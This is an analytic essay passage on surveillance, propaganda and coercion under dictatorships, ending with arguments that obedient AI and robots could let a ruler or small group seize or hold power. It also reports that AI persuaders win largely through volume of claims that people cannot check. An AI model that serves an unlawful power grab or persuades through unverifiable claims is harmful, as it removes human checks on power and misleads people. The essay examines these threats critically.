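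A register also depends on clerks who are willing to maintain it. *The administrative concealment of the fate of the persecuted Jews* (2022) examines how accurately and willingly Dutch municipalities, the state inspectorate of registers and the Jewish Council processed the data. Lentz and his colleagues had designed the register for ordinary administration and research in a democracy, but an occupying army could use it within a year.

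### What the Stasi's informers did to East Germany

East Germany's rulers relied on quiet surveillance more than open violence. In the 1980s the Stasi had about 85,000 regular staff and 142,000 unofficial informers in a country of some 16 million. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) describes how officers chose ordinary people as informers and told them to carry on as usual, so that they could report on friends and colleagues. The Stasi seldom forced people to inform. Its reports could keep a suspect from attending university or being promoted, and the suspect's relatives often suffered too.

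Lichter and colleagues studied how this affected people in the long run. They could not simply compare counties with many and few informers, because the Stasi may have sent more informers to places where people already distrusted the state. Instead, they made use of the fact that the Stasi's district offices decided for themselves how closely to watch their territory, even though East Germany was highly centralised. They paired neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a district border and predicted each county's number of informers from the average in the rest of its district. They then linked these numbers to a survey that had followed East Germans since 1990, assigning each person to the county where they had lived before the Wall fell.

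Operative informers, those who did the actual spying, made up 0.38 per cent of the population in the average county, and the share ranged from 0.12 to 1.03 per cent. An increase of one standard deviation, or about 0.14 percentage points, had these effects:

- trust in strangers fell by about 0.1 of a standard deviation;
- the share of people who intended to vote fell by 4.5 percentage points;
- monthly income fell by about 84 euros;
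- the time people spent unemployed rose by 1.4 percentage points.

The survey asked about trust in 2003 and 2008, so the damage lasted well over a decade after the Stasi closed. The effect on trust is modest, but the effect on income is about the same as that of 0.6 fewer years of schooling.

The design is careful, but it relies on small differences. Informer density differed by an average of 0.149 percentage points between neighbouring counties in different districts, compared with 0.121 between neighbours in the same district. The pairs did not differ significantly in industry, population or voting before the war, which supports a causal reading. The number of informers is also a proxy for everything else the local Stasi did, such as making arrests, so the results measure the harm done by the whole apparatus. They do not show how much the Stasi learned from it.

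### The dictator's information problem

A ruler who punishes criticism gives people a reason to hide what they think. Suppose three citizens in ten oppose him and half of them say so, so he hears complaints from 15 per cent of the population. If he then punishes critics so harshly that only one opponent in a hundred speaks, complaints fall to 0.3 per cent. But complaints would also be 0.3 per cent if six in ten opposed him and one opponent in two hundred spoke. The more he frightens people, the less he can learn from their silence. The economist Ronald Wintrobe called this the dictator's dilemma in *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998).

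A ruler who knew how many people disliked him might still not see a revolt coming. The economist Timur Kuran explained why in *Now Out of Never* (1991), using a society of ten people. Each will protest only once a certain share of the society is protesting, because protest is safer in a crowd. One person needs no company, two need 20 per cent, and the rest need 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100 per cent. The first person protests alone, which makes 10 per cent, and nobody follows. But if one of the two who needed 20 per cent becomes slightly braver and needs only 10, he joins. That makes 20 per cent, which brings in the next person, and the protest grows until nine of the ten have joined. Before the first protest, a ruler would see almost no difference between the two societies.

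Dictatorships use secret informers to try to get around the problem, since informers hear what people say in private. Informers work less well once people know about them. The historian Richard Popplewell, whom Lichter and colleagues quote, thought the Stasi's presence prevented independent discussion "in all but the smallest groups". This made opposition harder to organise and left informers with less to hear.

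The Stasi knew the organised opposition well, but it could not tell how many other people would join it. In June 1989 it correctly counted about 2,500 people in opposition groups. On 31 August its head, Erich Mielke, asked his commanders whether they were about to face another uprising like that of June 1953, and one of them assured him that they were not. On 9 October about 70,000 people marched in Leipzig, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later.

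Fear was only part of the problem. Stasi reports mentioned widespread anger about shortages and travel restrictions, but Erich Honecker, the party leader, said after his fall that he had never paid much attention to the reports because he could learn the same things from the Western media. As with Mao's officials and their false harvest figures, a ruler learns bad news only if someone reports it and he is willing to hear it.

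### Facial recognition and unrest in China

Computers had made records easy to find by the 1990s, but people still had to recognise the faces on camera footage. Facial recognition automated that step. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, studied what happened when Chinese police bought it. From nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, they picked out those with 7,837 facial-recognition firms and matched them with 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. In one contract, a city police department in Heilongjiang ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

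When unrest in a prefecture, roughly a city and its surrounding counties, rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of facial recognition technology rose by about 0.2 of a standard deviation in the next quarter. It was harder to tell whether the technology reduced unrest, because the police bought it where they expected trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects unrest but which the police cannot control. A storm, for example, can keep people at home or add to their grievances. The researchers used an algorithm to find the combinations of weather conditions that best predicted local unrest on days when there was unrest elsewhere in China. They then checked whether the same kind of weather led to less unrest in places that had already bought more of the technology.

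A stock of police AI one standard deviation larger cut the effect of such weather by about a quarter. The cut was about half when police had also bought high-resolution cameras, but cameras alone made no detectable difference. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies had no clear effect either. Police departments with more AI hired fewer people a year later, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol.

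Unlike the weather, the purchases were under people's control, so prefectures with a lot of AI may have been quieter for some other reason. The estimate of a quarter is also imprecise, and in two of its four versions it is significant only at the 10 per cent level. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI. Still, this is the best evidence so far that AI surveillance helps a dictatorship suppress protest.

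Suppressing protest may make it harder for a government to learn about grievances. The central government learns from a local protest that people are angry and often which official they blame. The political scientist Peter Lorentzen has argued that China's leaders tolerate some reporting of local unrest for this reason. If cameras deter people from protesting, their grievances remain but the leaders no longer hear about them.

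### AI surveillance in 2025 and 2026

*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six systems that governments have used. Three monitor streets: Flock Safety's number-plate readers in the United States, police vans with live facial recognition in Britain, and Sfera, the system behind Moscow's cameras. The other three are SlimmeCheck, Lavender and the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. Amsterdam tested SlimmeCheck on welfare applicants. Lavender, according to Israeli journalists, rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to armed groups. The Integrated Joint Operations Platform, in Xinjiang, combines police, travel and other records to flag people as suspicious.

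The three researchers had expected the dangerous features to differ sharply between democracies and dictatorships, but found them in both. Governments passed administrative data to the police, the law left gaps, and staff ignored rules requiring a human to check the machine. Some systems recorded traits that identified members of vulnerable groups. The six cases cannot show how common these problems are, partly because they were chosen for having enough public information in English. Finding the same problems in both kinds of state also does not mean that the systems were equally harmful. Amsterdam published its tests of SlimmeCheck and dropped it when a trial showed bias. The Xinjiang platform, by contrast, flagged about 24,000 people in the south of the region in one week of June 2017, and officials sent more than 15,000 of them to internment camps.

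Governments have also begun using language models, or at least planning to use them. Axios reported in March 2025 that the US State Department would use AI to search the social media accounts of tens of thousands of foreign students for apparent support for Hamas. In October 2025 OpenAI said it had banned ChatGPT accounts with apparent links to Chinese government bodies. Some of their users had asked for help designing tools to monitor social media, and one wanted a system to track the travel of Uyghurs whom the police considered high-risk. These requests are evidence of what some officials or contractors want, but not that anyone built the tools or that they worked.

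### The cost of reading everything

AI lowers the cost of reading and judging messages more than that of any other step in surveillance. Phones and card payments already identify people and record much of what they do, and databases made these records quick to retrieve decades ago. But until recently, a person had to read a message to tell whether it was a joke or a plan.

If 16 million people each write 500 words a day, they produce 8 billion words. A fast reader who gets through 240 words a minute for eight hours manages about 115,000, so reading everything would take nearly 70,000 people, almost as many as the Stasi's whole staff. In 2025 some small commercial language models cost about ten US cents per million tokens, the word fragments by which companies charge, so a model could read the same 8 billion words for roughly a thousand dollars a day.

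A model that reads everything can still misjudge people. Suppose one person in a thousand is an opponent, and a model catches nine in ten of them but also wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag about 174,000 of the 16 million people, and roughly eleven out of every twelve would be harmless. A police force that wanted to arrest only opponents would need a large staff to check the list. Such a model is most useful to the most brutal rulers, who do not mind punishing harmless people and can skip the checking, as Stalin's police often did with much cruder lists.

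### Better information or more false data

AI could ease one part of the information problem. Satellite images can show a failed harvest that officials are afraid to report, although better data alone would not make a centrally run economy efficient. A government can also use models to infer people's opinions from behaviour they rarely think to disguise, such as what they search for at night or whom they meet.

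People will adapt once they know this, much as East Germans learned to avoid political talk in company. The political scientist Eddie Yang tested a version of this idea in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, using data on censorship in China. A model learns to recognise dissent from examples, and frightened people write fewer of them. Yang found that AI was less accurate at censoring when there had already been more censorship and repression, and that its accuracy fell most during crises, when people began to say what they really thought. Adding more data of the same kind did not easily fix the problem, but data from freer countries helped.

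Officials can also corrupt the system's data. A local police chief who fears blame can leave incidents out of the database, and one who wants to look busy can flag too many people. With AI, a ruler needs fewer staff who might lie to him, but he still depends on the people who choose what data to enter and who report the results.

AI probably helps a ruler much more to find individual opponents than to learn how many people would turn against him. He may not mind, if he can arrest the first few protesters before anyone joins them. In Kuran's example, removing the one person who would protest alone is enough to keep the other nine at home. But if the ruler misses that person, he may not be able to tell from his files what will happen next. A few months after the Wall fell, pollsters asked East Germans whether, a year earlier, they had expected a peaceful revolution, and 76 per cent said it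 had taken them completely by surprise. A model given all their letters would still have had to predict what they would do once their neighbours were marching, and many of them could not have predicted that themselves.

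## Propaganda by radio and by AI

A ruler may try to change what people think even if he cannot find out what it is. Before radio, he needed newspapers, which only literate people could read, or speakers, who could reach only as many people as fitted into a hall. A radio talk cost about the same to make for ten listeners as for ten million, and listeners could not answer back. Transmitters were also expensive and easy to find, so a government could secure a monopoly of mass communication by refusing everyone else a licence. Friedrich and Brzezinski list this monopoly among the features of totalitarian dictatorship.

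In Germany, the state postal company and private investors set up nine regional broadcasters in 1923 and 1924. By the end of 1933, almost 5 million of the country's 65 million people were paying a subscription of two marks a month, and several people usually shared a set. The governments of the Weimar Republic, the democracy that Hitler destroyed, kept politics off the air until 1929 and then used radio to defend themselves. In late 1932 they put all the regional companies under the Interior Ministry. When Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, he took over a centralised system that his opponents had built.

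### German radio before and after January 1933

Joseph Goebbels, Hitler's propaganda minister, claimed in August 1933 that the Nazis could not have taken power without radio. In *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015) tested how much radio had helped the Nazis. They calculated the strength of the radio signal in 958 districts from the position, frequency and power of each transmitter and the terrain around it. They compared this with the share of households that subscribed to radio in April of 1931, 1932 and 1933. A stronger signal brought in more subscribers only within a certain range, because reception was too poor below that range and already good above it.

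Until 1929 German radio carried almost no politics. From then until January 1933 it favoured the government, and the Nazis made only four appearances. In the five weeks before the election of March 1933 they made 28, and Hitler gave 16 of those speeches.

In 1928, the Nazis did no better or worse where radio reception was good. In September 1930, their vote grew more slowly in those places. Their gain was about 1.8 percentage points smaller in a district where the predicted share of radio subscribers was 8.2 points higher. In March 1933, the same difference in subscribers added about one point to the Nazi vote. Adena and colleagues estimate that without radio the Nazis would have won 22.3 per cent of the vote instead of 18.2 per cent in 1930, and 41.0 per cent instead of 43.9 per cent in 1933.

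Goebbels was therefore largely wrong. The Nazi vote rose from 2.6 per cent in 1928 to 37.3 per cent in July 1932 while radio was mostly against the party, and Hitler gained control of radio only after he became chancellor. Radio may have mattered more in March 1933, when the Nazis and their nationalist allies won just under 52 per cent. If the Nazis had won 2.9 points less, the coalition would not have had a majority, unless those votes had gone to the allies. But the Nazis had also arrested Communist leaders and attacked their opponents' meetings, and the law that let Hitler rule without parliament needed a two-thirds majority anyway.

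The democratic government seems to have used radio more effectively than Hitler did. Assuming four voters per subscription, Adena and colleagues estimate that the broadcasts of 1930 persuaded 37 per cent of their audience not to vote for extremists, while those of 1933 persuaded 10 per cent to vote Nazi. The comparison understates the Nazis' skill as propagandists, because they had only five weeks, aimed mainly at poor workers, few of whom owned a radio, and had to win people over to a party, which is harder than putting them off one.

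The study also attributes 58 per cent of new party members in early 1933 to radio. That seems high as a measure of persuasion, since many people joined at that time to protect their careers. Radio may simply have convinced them that the Nazis would stay in power.

Much of Germany has few hills to block radio signals, so reception depended mainly on distance from transmitters, which stood near big cities. City people differed from villagers in many other ways. Adena and colleagues adjusted for population, earlier votes and distance from large cities, and the results also held when they allowed for newspapers, cinemas and Hitler's speeches. The change in radio's effect, from hurting the Nazis in 1930 to helping them in 1933, is better evidence that radio itself affected votes than any of these adjustments, because a fixed difference between town and country would not easily produce it.

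### Listeners who already agreed

Once in power, the Nazis promoted the cheap Volksempfänger radio and excused more people from the licence fee. The share of households with a radio rose from a third in 1934 to 65 per cent in 1938. Local party branches organised group listening, and "wireless wardens" reported neighbours who tuned in to foreign stations.

Elections no longer revealed what Germans thought, so Adena and colleagues looked at antisemitic letters to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer* and at the number of Jews deported from each city before 1942, when deportations still depended heavily on denunciations by neighbours. Where the radio signal was one standard deviation stronger, there were 22 per cent more letters and 21 per cent more deportations. Radio had no clear effect on the attacks on synagogues in November 1938, which party officials had organised.

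These effects varied widely between cities. Adena and colleagues used massacres of Jews during the Black Death, around 1349, as a sign of long-standing local antisemitism. In cities with such a massacre, the effect of radio was roughly three times the average. In cities that had a medieval Jewish community but no massacre, a stronger radio signal was associated with 28 per cent fewer deportations and 45 per cent fewer letters. Propaganda seems to have backfired there, perhaps because listeners knew that what they heard about Jews was false and came to trust the regime less.

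Radio also had a larger effect in places that had voted more heavily for an antisemitic party in 1924, which is a more direct measure of opinion in the 1930s than events six centuries earlier. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that propaganda worked best on people who already agreed with it. The evidence that it backfired is weaker and rests mostly on the medieval massacres. Broadcasts might also have reduced deportations by frightening Jews into emigrating, although that would not explain why fewer people wrote to *Der Stürmer*.

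### Hate radio in Rwanda

Rwanda is a better place to study the effects of radio because its hills block signals in an almost random pattern. During the 1994 genocide, the station Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM) called for the extermination of the Tutsi minority and told the Hutu majority that killers would go unpunished. Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, compared radio reception in each village with the number of people later prosecuted for violence there.

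Participation in the genocide was 12 to 13 per cent higher where RTLM coverage was one standard deviation higher. Another station, which did not incite genocide, had no such effect. Yanagizawa-Drott attributes the participation of about 51,000 perpetrators, or 10 per cent of the roughly 509,000 prosecuted, to RTLM.

RTLM accounted for about 22,000 of the militias' 77,000 members and accomplices, but only about 7 per cent of the 432,000 people who took part outside the militias. Most of the 22,000 lived in villages near others with good reception, and only 6,000 joined because of reception in their own village. This fits with interviews in which perpetrators described local leaders recruiting men face to face.

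Other researchers doubt that the station mattered even this much. Straus observes in *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects* that Rwanda has become the textbook example of hate speech causing genocide. According to an abstract quoted in Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide*, he examined the reach, timing and content of the broadcasts, interviewed perpetrators, and rejected the usual view that RTLM was a primary cause. In FIRE's *Research casts more doubt on the assumption that ‘hate speech’ causes violence*, Gordon Danning describes his own article and objects that being able to receive a station is different from listening to it. FIRE campaigns for free speech, so it has a stake in this conclusion, but the objection is reasonable.

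Newer and more accurate data suggest that violence was more likely to begin immediately in areas RTLM reached, but that overall participation there was not significantly higher. If so, the station helped to start the killing more than it helped to recruit killers. Even by Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate, nine in ten perpetrators would have taken part without its broadcasts.

In both countries, the effect of radio depended heavily on who controlled the transmitters. Adena and colleagues conclude that keeping extremists off the air can protect a fragile democracy, and the results for 1930 support this. But the same central control let Hitler undo the effect of four years of pro-government radio in five weeks. A democratic government that can keep extremists off the air has to consider who will control the radio if it loses an election.

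### A separate conversation with each person

One reason propaganda can backfire is that a broadcaster sends the same words to believers and sceptics, whereas a person who calls at the door can adapt to whoever answers. Long before AI, dictatorships had people to make such visits. A 14-minute conversation with each of East Germany's 16 million inhabitants would have taken about 470,000 working days, or less than a quarter of a day for each of the ruling party's more than 2 million members. The harder problem was finding enough members who were well informed, patient and still convinced themselves.

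Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI persuades people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They ran four experiments in Britain between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged written messages with a person or an AI without knowing which, and then rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

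| Persuaders | Preparation | Average shift in opinion, compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | None | 4.7 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice; typically about 10,000 earlier conversations at work | 6.9 points |
| 87 of the best performers in a tournament of 1,154 people | About three hours of practice | 7.2 points |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | About eight hours of paid research on topics they had helped to choose | 8.3 points |
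| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About eight more hours, including practice against the AI | 9.7 points |
| AI models from several companies | Instructions to persuade by giving information | About 13 points |

No human persuader did better than the AI average by more than chance would explain, and a top prize of £1,000 did not close the gap.

The AI's main advantage was the amount it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived within a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters, and it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could barely tell which persuaders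 were making things up, which would help a government that wants to lie.

AI also did better than radio had with people who disagreed. Of the participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the various groups of people. But the proposals were about ordinary British policies, and changing someone's mind about these is much easier than making them hate their neighbours. The experiment therefore does not show that AI would have succeeded where Nazi radio backfired.

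In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who talked to an AI gave an average of 21 pence more than the control group, and those who talked to professional canvassers gave 7 pence more. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for seven years.

Most of these effects faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again. Among the 2,782 people who answered the policy questions, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. When participants received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after the donation experiment, the AI no longer made a detectable difference to how much they gave.

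### From a changed answer to a loyal population

A two-point shift that lasts for months could decide a close election. But a dictator needs people to stay loyal when food runs short or crowds gather in the street, and nobody has tested whether AI can achieve that. Having the AI talk to people every week would cost little, but no one knows whether the effects would accumulate or whether people would stop paying attention.

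The participants in these experiments were also paid volunteers with nothing to fear. A citizen who talks to a government chatbot will assume that the police can read the conversation, especially if the chatbot draws on files about him, so he has good reason to pretend to be persuaded. The dictator's dilemma would then apply to propaganda too, because the government could not be sure whom it had persuaded.

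Propaganda can also help a ruler without convincing anyone. The political scientist Haifeng Huang surveyed Chinese students for *Propaganda as Signaling* (2015). Those who knew the government's messages better were not more satisfied with the government, but they thought it stronger and were less willing to join protests. Dull slogans may be enough for this purpose, so a more persuasive AI would add little.

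### Rival voices

The best reason to expect limits on AI propaganda is that a government's opponents can use AI too. If an opposition group or a foreign broadcaster has a model as good as the government's, its propaganda may partly cancel out the government's. Hackenburg and colleagues add that cheap persuasion could help small campaigns compete with rich ones. However, their participants heard from one persuader at a time, so the experiments did not test what happens when two AIs argue for opposite sides.

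Some evidence from older media suggests that a rival source can change how people vote. Adena and colleagues cite an estimate that an independent Russian television channel persuaded 65 per cent of its potential audience not to vote for the government's party in 1999. A state-controlled company took over the channel less than two years later.

Access to outside information does not always turn people against a ruler. Holger Kern and Jens Hainmueller found in *Opium for the Masses* (2009) that East Germans who could watch West German television were more satisfied with their government, probably because they watched it mainly for entertainment. For *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave Beijing students free tools to get around internet censorship. Free access alone had little effect, because few students used it to read foreign news. Students whom the researchers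 also encouraged to read foreign news kept reading it and became more critical of the government.

A ruler can also stop his people from using rival AI. Sania and colleagues list internet shutdowns and bans on news sites and social media among existing methods of information control, and a government could block foreign chatbots in the same way. Equal access to AI would not solve the problem because, as Hackenburg and colleagues point out, AI companies can decide which positions their models will argue for. In a dictatorship, those companies answer to the ruler. China has required public AI services to uphold "core socialist values" since 2023.

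Models that anyone can download are harder to suppress, because they can run on a private computer without an internet connection. They resemble the ordinary radio sets on which some Germans secretly listened to the BBC during the Second World War, at the risk of prison or worse. A downloaded model can help someone see through the government's arguments, but unlike the BBC, it can't report the day's events. It has no information about anything that happened after its training unless someone provides it.

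## Armies, police and the need for obedience

A ruler whose propaganda fails can still use force, and industry greatly increased the force a state could bring to one place. In August 1842, when strikes spread through the cotton towns of Lancashire, the British government sent soldiers from London by train, and they reached Manchester the next day. Marching there would have taken well over a week.

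Railways mattered even more for feeding armies than for moving them. Soldiers can walk to a battle, but horse-drawn wagons have to carry their food, and the horses need food too. Armies therefore lived largely off the land they crossed, so its harvest limited their size. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012) note in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* that Napoleon's troops had to keep moving or starve. A railway could bring food and shells from far away every day, while the telegraph let a commander direct units he could not see. Factories supplied the weapons. A soldier with a musket could fire about three shots a minute, whereas the Maxim machine gun of 1884 could fire about 600. When war broke out in August 1914, Germany moved roughly 3 million men in about 11,000 trains within a few weeks.

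### Railways and the size of armies

Onorato and his co-authors collected figures on the armies of thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. These are the averages for years in which a power was at war:

| Century | Average size of armed forces | Share of population |
|---|---|---|
| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% |
| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% |
| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7% |
| 20th | 2,763,000 | 3.4% |

They then compared each country's wartime forces before and after three dates. After 1789 there was no clear change, although many scholars believe that the French Revolution created the mass army by calling the whole nation to arms. After 1859, when France made the first major military use of railways in its Italian campaign, forces were larger by about 2 million men, and their share of the population was 2.1 percentage points higher. After 1970, when cruise missiles were becoming practical, this share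 fell back to roughly its pre-1859 level.

Many things besides railways changed after 1859, so Onorato and colleagues also counted kilometres of track. Countries with more track mobilised more of their people, and once the analysis included track and missiles, the dates no longer made a significant difference. They also cite research showing that governments expecting war tended to take over their railways but, with a few exceptions, did not build more of them. This counts against the possibility that governments built more railways because they wanted big armies.

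The two world wars account for most of the increase. The share of people under arms was no higher in the nineteenth century than in the seventeenth, even though the railways had arrived. Railways are therefore a good explanation of how large an army could be, but not of how large a government chose to make it. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), the published version of the study, makes the stronger claim that railways significantly increased the actual size of armed forces. This claim fits the average number of soldiers better than the average share of the population under arms.

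The French Revolution may still have contributed. HistoryNet argues that the mass call-up of 1793, though brief and incomplete, established an idea of public service that nineteenth-century bureaucracies later put into practice. The data are compatible with this. Literacy, which Onorato and colleagues used as a rough measure of nationalism, was associated with larger armies only where there were also railways.

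Armies shrank in the late twentieth century, probably in part because missiles and guided bombs could destroy a target from far away. In the late 1970s, Soviet planners feared that American precision weapons would defeat their plan to push a mass army across Europe. The evidence is weaker than for railways, because great powers fought few wars after 1970 and the countries that acquired cruise missiles may have had other reasons to cut their forces. Still, the decline in army size is a precedent for the claim that better weapons can reduce a state's need for soldiers.

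### Soldiers who came from the crowd

Before the railways, rulers recruited mainly the poor, and often foreigners. In some battles of the Thirty Years War, more than four-fifths of the troops under Swedish command were foreign. Later, to fill armies of millions, governments had to conscript nearly everyone. Austria ended most exemptions for the wealthy in 1868 and Russia in 1874, while Britain did not introduce conscription until 1916.

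These soldiers had to be willing to fight. The economists Alberto Alesina, Bryony Reich and Alessandro Riboni argue, in an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars* (2017), that elites therefore provided public services, took less for themselves and taught people to think of themselves as one nation. Some governments also extended the vote. Conscription also made it harder for rulers to use the army at home, because conscripts sent against strikers might have been strikers themselves the year before.

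### Petrograd, Kiel and Leipzig

In March 1917 (February in the Russian calendar), strikes and protests over bread in Petrograd, the Russian capital, grew into a revolution. Tsar Nicholas II telegraphed an order to end the unrest, and on 11 March troops shot dozens of people. Soldiers of the Volynsky regiment, some of whom had taken part, decided that night not to shoot again. In the morning they killed their captain and went to the neighbouring barracks to persuade others to join them, since a small mutiny would probably have ended in executions. By evening more than 60,000 soldiers had mutinied, and within two more days almost the whole garrison of about 170,000 had done so.

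Nicholas sent troops from the front by train, but they never fought their way into the city. Meanwhile a member of parliament took over the transport ministry and used the railway telegraph to announce the revolution at stations across the country. Nicholas abdicated on 15 March. The railways and telegraph had helped him field a huge army, but they depended on railwaymen and operators who could also work for his opponents.

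The German sailors who mutinied in late October 1918 were mainly trying to stay alive. Their government had already asked for an armistice when the admirals ordered the fleet out for a last battle against the British. Crews refused to sail, and stokers put out the fires under the boilers. Officers arrested hundreds of men, and other sailors demonstrated in Kiel for their release. A patrol fired on the demonstrators on 3 November and killed at least seven, but by the next evening the mutineers controlled the city. Sailors then carried the revolt to other towns by train, and the Kaiser lost his throne on 9 November.

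Local party officials made the decisive choice at the Leipzig march of 9 October 1989, which people often describe as another case of security forces refusing to shoot. About 8,000 armed men were waiting in the city, and when some 70,000 people marched, the officials pulled the armed men back without clear instructions from Berlin. Some members of the workers' militia failed to report for duty that day, but nobody gave a general order to fire, so we do not know how many would have obeyed it. Soviet tanks had crushed the East German uprising of 1953, but in 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev kept his troops in their barracks.

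### Beijing and Józefów

Four months before the Leipzig march, the Chinese army had obeyed orders to suppress the protests in Beijing. Xu Qinxian, the general commanding the 38th Army, refused to lead his men against the protesters. The authorities court-martialled and imprisoned him, and other officers led his army into the city. On the night of 3 June, soldiers from several armies shot their way through the streets and killed at least several hundred people. Xu's refusal did not stop the operation, despite his seniority, because the army had other commanders and units.

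Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992) is the best-known study of obedience when refusing was fairly safe. It follows Reserve Police Battalion 101, just under 500 men, mostly from Hamburg. Many were middle-aged, working-class fathers who had grown up before the Nazis came to power. On 13 July 1942 their commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, told them to round up the Jews of the Polish village of Józefów and shoot everyone except men fit for work. Trapp, visibly upset, said that older men who did not feel up to it could step out. About a dozen did, and the others killed roughly 1,500 people that day.

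More men dropped out once the shooting began. Browning estimates that 10 to 20 per cent of those assigned to the firing squads avoided shooting or asked to stop. The battalion then left more of the shooting to auxiliaries from Soviet territory, while its policemen cleared houses and guarded trains. By the end of 1943 the battalion had shot at least 38,000 Jews and put about 45,000 more on trains to the Treblinka extermination camp.

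Browning found no case in which a German suffered severe punishment for refusing to kill unarmed civilians. He thinks most of the men killed because they did not want to look weak or leave an unpleasant job to their comrades, and because they had learned to regard Jews as outside their own community. Daniel Goldhagen, in *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996), used many of the same records to argue that the men killed because they hated Jews and thought the killing right. Both relied on interrogations from the 1960s, when the former policemen had good reason to present themselves as reluctant. On either account, the men had a real chance to refuse, but few did.

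### Why some refused and others obeyed

Fear of punishment does not explain the difference. The Volynsky soldiers mutinied at the risk of execution, while most of Trapp's men obeyed when they risked little more than contempt by refusing.

Who the victims are has more effect on whether soldiers and police obey. Soldiers in Petrograd had orders to shoot people who were much like their own families and who shouted to them in their own language. The policemen at Józefów were foreigners killing members of a minority that their government had described as enemies for nine years. This is one reason a ruler worried about his army may keep a separate guard or bring in troops from a distant province.

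Whether enforcers obey also depends on what they expect their comrades to do. Kuran's example of the ten protesters applies to soldiers too, because a mutiny is safer to join once others have joined. In Petrograd, a few determined men found thousands who were almost ready to follow them. At Józefów, the wish to stick with their comrades made men more likely to kill. Mutiny becomes still more likely when the regime looks close to collapse, as Germany's did in October 1918, because men no longer expect it to be there to punish or promote them.

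These few famous cases cannot show how often enforcers refuse orders, but they suggest that refusal is more effective at bringing down a weakened ruler than at protecting a despised group. It did very little for Stalin's victims in 1937 or for Jews in occupied Poland. If machines replaced enforcers, large popular uprisings would lose much of their power, but persecuted minorities might lose less, because refusal has seldom protected them.

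### The argument about AI

Amodei wrote in January 2026 that the need for people to carry out orders limits how repressive today's autocracies can be, and that autocracies using AI would have no such limit. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that even a dictator depends on a coalition of supporters who can abandon him. He would need them much less if he had drones, robots and AI officials that followed his commands.

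The most detailed version comes from Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*. They are writing about AI that surpasses top human experts in areas such as weapons design and hacking, and that can control robots as capable as soldiers. No such AI existed when they wrote. Their argument needs five claims:

1. Rulers depend on many enforcers, who sometimes refuse.
2. Machines will be able to do the enforcers' work.
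3. Governments will deploy these machines widely.
4. The machines will obey one person or a small group, even when the orders are unlawful.
5. Nobody else will be able to stop them.

The history above supports the first claim, as long as nobody takes "sometimes" to mean "usually". Each of the others is open to dispute.

### Fuel, spare parts and repairs

Even if a drone needs no pilot, people have to charge, arm and repair it. In 2011 the US Air Force estimated that keeping one Predator drone in the air for 24 hours took 168 people. In *Tearing at the Seams*, von Knebel (2026) accepts that drones are unlikely to replace everyone who works in defence in the near future, but expects them to reduce governments' reliance on citizen soldiers.

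Davidson and colleagues avoid this objection by assuming that AI can also do physical work, including in the factories that make the weapons. A ruler would need such AI to rule without any willing helpers. Until it exists, the ruler would still depend on people, but on fewer of them and in different jobs.

Technicians are a weaker check than soldiers. When the Volynsky regiment refused to shoot, the tsar lost the use of it that morning. If drone mechanics went on strike, drones that were already charged could still fly, and those might be enough to break up a demonstration. Mechanics also work far from the crowd and may not know what their drones will do. But their refusal would matter more in a long occupation than in a coup, because a ruler who wanted to hold a country for years would need them back at work.

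The number of weapons may not be a serious limit. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that one deadly, insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit in one large aircraft hangar. This calculation covers only the space the drones would take up. They would also need power, targets and a way to recognise those targets, and nobody has built such a force.

### Why a government might hand over its army

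Davidson and colleagues expect armies to be cautious at first and then automate because they fear falling behind rivals. A crisis could speed this up, since warnings about a coup at home would seem speculative compared with a foreign army at the border. Von Knebel thinks autocracies would hesitate less than democracies to use controversial weapons.

This seems plausible for weapons aimed at other countries. But a government can automate its air defences without automating its riot police, and dictators have often accepted weaker armies to protect themselves from coups. A dictator who distrusts his generals might welcome obedient machines or worry about who programmed them.

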